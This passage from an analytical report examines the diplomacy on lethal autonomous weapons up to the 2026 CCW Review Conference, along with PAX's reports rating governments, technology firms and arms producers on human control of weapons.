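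Some states have since left the earlier bans. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All of them border Russia, which never joined either treaty, and they decided they might need the weapons to stop an invasion. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

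The great majority of parties have stayed. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos among the major disarmament events of that autumn. Still, the withdrawals expose a weakness in treaties written without a weapon's main users. Members must feel safe enough to do without a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps. A government on Russia's border would also ask whether it could safely do without autonomous drones, and probably sooner, since it can see them developing in the war next door. Struyk's answer in 2017 was that security is collective and that a weapon of this kind makes everyone less safe, which may be true of the world as a whole but would do little to reassure Estonia.

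### From nineteen states to the General Assembly

In mid-2017, Struyk counted 19 states in favour of a ban and more than 70 taking part in the CCW's discussions. After three years of informal meetings, the CCW had set up a group of governmental experts, which she regarded as the usual route to negotiations there. The group was due to meet that August, but the meeting was cancelled because some states had not paid their dues. Struyk noted that development of the technology had not paused. The experts first met in November.

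Moyes was more worried about the CCW's rules than about the money. The CCW interprets consensus so that almost any state can block the agenda for further work, which leaves everyone "at the mercy" of whoever wants to go slowest. He suggested that interested states, international organisations and campaigners also hold meetings outside the CCW. These would not have to produce a separate treaty, but they would let like-minded governments get to know each other and work out practical proposals, which might give the Geneva talks momentum. Struyk mentioned the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly as other possible venues, and thought several treaties might be needed because police could use such weapons too.

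Governments eventually did much of what Moyes proposed. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in 2023, and Austria hosted a worldwide one in 2024. In December 2023 the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later, 166 states voted for a second resolution, which set up informal consultations in New York that were open to all. Neither resolution started negotiations. They increased the pressure on the CCW but left it as the forum that was supposed to produce a treaty.

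### From a total ban to two tiers

Over the same years, PAX went from demanding only a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as it did in 2014, to also demanding rules for other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this combination a two-tier approach, and the ICRC has promoted a version of it since 2021.

The two-tier proposal is partly a retreat from PAX's old demand and partly an extension of it. PAX no longer has to persuade navies that their missile defences are not autonomous, which makes it easier for states that own these defences to support a treaty. The second tier also covers weapons that the old demand would have left alone. The drawback is that nearly everything now depends on where the line between the tiers is drawn.

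The Dutch government started from an opposing position but came to a similar formula. In 2016, it agreed with its advisory councils that a moratorium was unfeasible. It also accepted their idea of a "wider loop", in which people could keep meaningful control by choosing the target type, the area and the moment of launch, even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards. When the councils later recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the government agreed, and in 2022 it joined several European countries in proposing a two-tier approach in Geneva.

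PAX can reasonably count this as progress, though it is hard to know how much PAX contributed. The agreement may also cover less than it seems to. If human control in the wider loop is enough, a weapon that searches for its own targets inside an area chosen by a commander is only partly autonomous, and would be regulated rather than banned. Struyk and Ekelhof had already rejected this as meaningful control in their Dutch journal article of 2013, the year before *Deadly Decisions*. A Dutch minister and a PAX campaigner could therefore endorse the same sentence about fully autonomous weapons but disagree about most of the weapons that armies want.

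### The Review Conference of 2026

By then the Netherlands chaired the expert group. The group's 2023 mandate from the CCW was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft revised at each session. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team, Brazil announced in September 2025 on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 countries supported negotiating on that basis.

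The group finished its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to the 4th, while Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on Saturday the 5th that 128 countries had agreed. The Dutch government called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The CCW has 128 member countries, and consensus means only that none of them objected. The text was non-binding. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it did not reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

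The Review Conference, a meeting of all CCW members in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to decide whether to open those negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years, with fifteen days of negotiation in each. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a committee of the General Assembly voted on 29 October by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and the United States voted against, although the United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. The vote sent the matter back to the CCW, where every state has a veto, unlike in the General Assembly.

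Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, almost exactly what Moyes had warned about. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters. That is far more than 19, but the two figures measure different things, since a state can support a binding instrument that bans very little.

The most detailed account of what happened next is by Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the proposed mandate as it lost one commitment after another:

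| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", either a protocol or an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work towards an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
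| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly had no instructions that allowed them to agree to any negotiations. The majority gave up the guarantee of a binding result, hoping to bring Russia and the United States along, but the outcome also left out the word "negotiate". It gives states until 2028 to elaborate something whose legal status they have not settled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement, but ABC News also quoted her as saying the glass was half full or half empty. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had hoped for a binding deal that year.

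The pessimistic reading of the outcome seems more accurate. The talks continue and have a date, but the states that prevented a commitment in 2026 can do so again in 2028, and the new mandate gives them no added reason not to. Before the conference, Løvold reported, the campaign had called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but states adopted such a mandate.

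The remaining option is the one Canada and Norway took, and Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty now have no other. The 98 states that support a treaty are not far short of the 122 that signed the landmine ban in Ottawa. But many poorer countries whose armies used landmines signed that ban, so it directly prevented a great deal of harm. Much of the most advanced work on autonomous weapons takes place in the United States, Russia and Israel, which would stay out, so a treaty would have to rely much more on stigma and financial pressure. A government would also have to convene the negotiations. The Netherlands chaired the earlier talks and knows the text better than any other country, but its vote against the nuclear ban suggests it would hesitate to lead a treaty its main ally rejects.

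## PAX's reports on weapons, governments and companies

PAX had to identify the makers of autonomous weapons before it could press them as it had pressed the makers of cluster munitions. Frank Slijper, who studies the arms industry for PAX, made a start in *Where to draw the line* (2017) by listing weapons that already did some of their own searching and attacking. In 2019 PAX began the series Reprogramming War, with reports on governments, technology companies and arms producers. *Conflicted Intelligence*, also in the series, examines how universities can keep their research out of such weapons.

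Struyk did not write the reports. Slijper thanked her and Daan Kayser for their input to the 2017 paper. Her name does not appear in the credits of the 2019 reports on governments and arms producers.

### A catalogue of weapons

Slijper worked from public sources, and PAX hired a consultancy, Armament Research Services, to check the technical details. His list includes loitering munitions, stealth drones, border guns and machines for use against animals. For each weapon, he named the maker and known buyers and described its automation, often in the maker's own words.

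He also changed what PAX meant by "automated", which Struyk and Ekelhof had defined largely by a weapon's surroundings. For Slijper, a weapon is automated as long as a person keeps meaningful control of its critical functions, and autonomous once nobody does. This is a better distinction, but it means that nobody can classify a weapon without knowing what its operator does, and manufacturers seldom publish that. Slijper wrote that PAX drew no conclusions about the level of human control in each case, although the paper's title suggests that it would.

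Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy, a 2.1-metre loitering munition with a 15-kilogram warhead that can stay in the air for nine hours. A crew launches it from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It then searches for radar signals and dives onto a transmitting radar without anyone approving that particular attack. By contrast, IAI advertises its Harop, which is slightly larger and can fly for six hours, as having a "man in the loop" and an ability to abort an attack.

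The Harpy therefore fits PAX's current description of an autonomous weapon, although it dates back to at least the 1990s, when China bought it. India, South Korea and Turkey also have it. It has probably attracted less alarm than newer drones because it targets equipment, but it cannot detect whether a family lives next to the radar it attacks.

The Harop is harder to judge than the contrast suggests. If the operator can only abort an attack, a person is on the loop, not in it. Whether the operator also picks the target matters more, and the advertising does not make clear how that works in practice. IAI later combined features of the Harpy and the Harop in the Mini Harpy. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) notes that the company promised control up to the last moment, but also said that the weapon would wait for a target to appear and destroy it "within seconds", which may leave the operator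 too little time to abort.

### Seven governments

*State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), the first report in the series, compares the countries it considers most heavily involved in military AI, again using public information. The table lists the main programmes in the report and each government's position as of early 2019.

| Country | Military programmes | Position on autonomous weapons |
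|---|---|---|
| United States | $2 billion over five years for AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; ATLAS, meant to let ground vehicles engage targets three times faster | Has a directive on autonomy in weapons; thought it too early to negotiate a treaty |
| China | Close merging of civilian and military research; Blowfish A2 armed helicopter drone | Would ban use but not development |
| Russia | Okhotnik strike drone, reportedly needing human approval to fire; Marker ground robot | Argued that such weapons could make fewer errors than people; pushed for shorter UN meetings |
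| United Kingdom | Taranis stealth drone; £2.5 million contract for a drone swarm | A human must direct lethal force, but a ban would have no practical effect |
| France | nEUROn stealth drone; study of fighter jets flying alongside drones | Proposed a non-binding political declaration |
| Israel | Harpy and SkyStriker loitering munitions; self-driving patrol vehicles on the Gaza border | Opposed a pre-emptive ban; pointed to possible gains in precision |
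| South Korea | SGR-A1 sentry robot; army research centre for AI; new drone unit | Wary of full autonomy, but opposed to regulation |

The comparison is most useful on definitions. Britain reserved "autonomous" for a system that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. France reserved it for weapons with no human supervision after activation and no place in the chain of command. No army would want a weapon outside the chain of command, so France gave up nothing by rejecting such weapons. Its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, could call it "out of the question" to let a machine decide to fire while the arms company Dassault developed the nEUROn for the French state.

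The United States was the only one of the seven with an official policy on these weapons, the Pentagon directive of 2012. In 2016 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, promised that there would always be a man in the loop for life-and-death decisions. But the phrase "man in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and a Pentagon spokesperson advised against describing it as a requirement. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve any weapon outside the permitted categories. Slijper and colleagues pointed out that the directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

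They concluded that there were clear signs of the start of an AI arms race, citing new military programmes, rising investment and more talk of falling behind. That conclusion is plausible for military AI as a whole but weaker for weapons that choose their own targets, because much of the evidence concerns other things. The DARPA money was for the "next wave" of AI technologies, and other examples include face recognition at Israeli checkpoints and a British-American contest to use drone swarms against wildfires.

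The report's conclusions also mistakenly credit only France with considering ethics in its national strategy, although the chapter on South Korea mentions that the 2016 Korean strategy referred to establishing ethics for AI.

The choice of countries was soon out of date. In C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, Slijper said he could not think of any state they had missed. Seven months later, he opened his report on arms producers with a drone from Turkey, which was not among the chosen countries. Some press coverage also claimed more than the research did. According to Quartz's *Killer robots must be stopped, Pax tells the world*, seven countries "are known to be developing" lethal autonomous weapons. Slijper and colleagues had written about increasingly autonomous weapons and declined to say how much human control each one had.

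### Fifty technology companies

Governments depend on outside companies for much of this work, and PAX thought those companies might be easier to influence. Two protests in 2018 gave some support to this view. More than 50 AI professors called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research university, after it opened a joint centre on military AI with the arms company Hanwha. KAIST denied any intention of developing killer robots and then ended the collaboration. Protests by Google's employees led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video. But the programme continued, and Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller company, Clarifai, kept working on it.

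PAX's next report, *Don't be evil?*, was named after Google's old motto. Slijper was the lead author. According to PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, the researchers selected 50 companies from 12 countries and judged whether each developed relevant technology, worked on relevant military projects, and had committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. They rated seven companies as "best practice", 22 as "medium concern" and 21 as "high concern".

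Google, one of the seven, ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people in its 2018 AI principles, and it told PAX that it had since carried out more than 100 reviews of projects and deals. The wording could still allow software for recognising objects in video, which has many purposes. VisionLabs, a Russian company, had a stricter rule. It said its contracts prohibited military use of its technology and that it monitored what its partners built. SoftBank, the Japanese company that then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business. Alex Caccia, head of the British company Animal Dynamics, says in PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* that it is futile to halt the development of autonomy but urgent to legislate against harmful uses.

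PAX named Amazon and Microsoft among the "highest risk" companies. It also named Anduril, Palantir, Clarifai and AerialX, which had not replied to repeated requests to define their position. Slijper asked why companies like Microsoft and Amazon did not deny that they were developing these weapons. The question is reasonable to ask a military contractor, but not denying something is different from admitting it, and many readers will have taken "highest risk" to mean that PAX had found evidence of such weapons.

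### Fifty arms producers

The problem is easier to see in the report on the arms industry, because the products are weapons and the best-rated companies make some of the more autonomous ones. Slijper sent 50 producers two questions, about their involvement in lethal autonomous weapons and about their policy. He then applied three criteria:

1. Is the company developing technology that is relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
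2. Does it work on increasingly autonomous weapons?
3. Has it committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons?

Eleven companies replied, and eight of them answered the questions. Elbit referred PAX to its public information, and IAI declined to take part. PAX rated four companies "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern", including Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, IAI, Elbit, Russia's Rostec and Turkey's STM in the last group.

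The four best-rated companies sent clear statements, but Slijper's own descriptions of their products complicate most of them.

| Company | What it wrote to PAX | What else it was involved in |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo (Italy) | It does not develop such weapons; a human must be in or on the loop | The nEUROn drone; part-ownership of the missile maker MBDA |
| Milrem (Estonia) | Humans should always control weapons; its own autonomy work is only for driving | A ground vehicle on which other companies mount weapons |
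| QinetiQ (UK) | Its policy prohibits any system able to fire without human intervention | The Taranis drone |
| Arquus (France) | A weapon must never open fire autonomously | Self-driving armoured vehicles |

For Leonardo, the answer to the first question is yes because it developed relevant technology. The answer to the second is also yes, because of the nEUROn drone and MBDA's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile. People assign this missile an area, where it looks for targets of a set type. Slijper cited the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which described it as the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets, with no mode for keeping a human in the loop. Leonardo's letter satisfied the third criterion and put the company in the best class. If Leonardo had not answered, Slijper's rules would have put it in the worst class, with IAI, even though its drone and missile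 would have been the same.

Leonardo's letter was not especially strict, since the company accepted a human on the loop, while Slijper's test for the best class was a clear policy of keeping a human *in* the loop. He judged BAE Systems more severely. The British company supported "human input" over the use of force, and he observed that input suggests a more distant role than control. A year earlier, BAE had told a German organisation, Facing Finance, that there should always be a human in the loop for the use of lethal force. It would probably have received a better rating if it had repeated that statement to PAX instead of sending a weaker one.

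Milrem told PAX that it always chose partners who shared its position. But Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had just test-fired anti-tank missiles from a modified version of Milrem's vehicle, and PAX rated both companies as high concern because they lacked a clear policy.

Slijper found Chinese companies very difficult, if not impossible, to contact by email, so two state-owned Chinese groups, AVIC and CASC, may have ended up in the worst class without having refused to answer. The class of medium concern also mixed different cases, because Slijper's rules put silent companies there if he did not know of any relevant work. At least 12 of its 16 companies had not answered, since only eight companies answered in total and four of those were rated best.

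PAX wants companies to publish policies, so marking them down for silence makes sense, and it gives them an easy way to improve their score. But the score measures disclosure at least as much as conduct. An investor who used it to find the most autonomous weapons would have been misled about Leonardo.

### What the makers' advertising can prove

The descriptions of the weapons have a related problem, since they too come largely from the companies. Slijper was aware of this, and wrote that arms producers had used "autonomous" as a selling point for years, but that many of them started to mention human control instead once the public debate began. Companies could therefore make a weapon sound more or less autonomous without changing it. Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile autonomous until 2014, whereas the Pentagon argued that it was only semi-autonomous. How the missile selects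 targets is classified. The Polish company WB Group advertised its Warmate loitering munition as "fully autonomous" and said in the same passage that the operator had full control.

People who explain how a weapon works provide better evidence. An engineer at the South Korean company DoDAAM told the BBC that its Super aEgis II gun turret originally had an automatic firing system. The buyers all asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake, so an operator now has to enter a password and then give a manual command before it can shoot. Slijper and colleagues included this in their chapter on South Korea. The engineer's account suggests that some armies want human control for practical reasons, though the company could presumably remove the safeguards if another customer asked.

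The Kargu, the Turkish drone Slijper opened with, is the most disputed case. It weighs less than seven kilograms, can fly for 30 minutes and carries a small explosive charge. Its maker, the state-owned company STM, claimed it could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". Taken literally, this means that a person chooses a spot and the drone flies there, as many guided missiles do. But STM was also adding AI, including facial recognition. *New Scientist* concluded that Turkey would be the first country to use drones able to find, track and kill people without human intervention. Slijper quoted both this conclusion and STM's claim.

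In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that drones had hunted down retreating forces there the year before. The panel mentioned "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and said they were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. Newspapers reported this as perhaps the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The panel did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, or say that they had killed anyone. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button.

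The panel's report is reasonable evidence that somebody used Kargu drones in Libya, but weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets. A drone can attack after losing its link because it recognises people by itself, or because an operator has already locked it onto a person. PAX cites this case, but the Harpy would be a stronger example, because its maker openly advertises that it finds and attacks radars by itself.

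### Company pledges since 2019

Several of the companies PAX praised have since changed their policies or their owners. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had included weapons, and this was the main commitment that had earned Google PAX's best rating. In the new version, Google commits to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but does not rule out weapons.

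SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai in 2021, though Boston Dynamics itself pledged in 2022 not to arm its general-purpose robots. EDGE, an arms group owned by the United Arab Emirates, bought a majority of Milrem in 2023, and Volvo sold Arquus to the Belgian company John Cockerill in 2024. The new owners may have kept the old policies, but a letter sent to PAX in 2019 does not oblige them to.

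A company that tries to restrict how customers use its products may be penalised for it. PAX had advised technology companies to write into their contracts that nobody may use their products in lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, sought similar assurances from the Pentagon on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security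 risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case is awkward for PAX's work with companies, because PAX had hoped that more companies speaking out would strengthen the norm of human control. A government that buys a lot of AI can punish a company that speaks out, as a warning to others, while its competitors take the contracts. PAX anticipated part of this in 2019, when Slijper warned that without a ban, an arms race would push less responsible companies to remove the human from the decision. He wanted states to take the lead.

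PAX's newer research is more pessimistic about voluntary limits. In 2026 it published a report with Privacy International, a British organisation that opposes surveillance. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* lists among the findings that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines, and that armies are testing increasingly autonomous weapons in battle. Google's reversal supports the first finding, but Anthropic's dispute is a counterexample.

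The new report also covers software that helps officers choose targets, which the 2019 rankings largely left out. PAX and Privacy International conclude that such software speeds up attacks so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong, because an army could use the time it saves to check each target more carefully. But the army would have to choose to do this, since neither a company's policy against killer robots nor a ban on fully autonomous weapons would require it.
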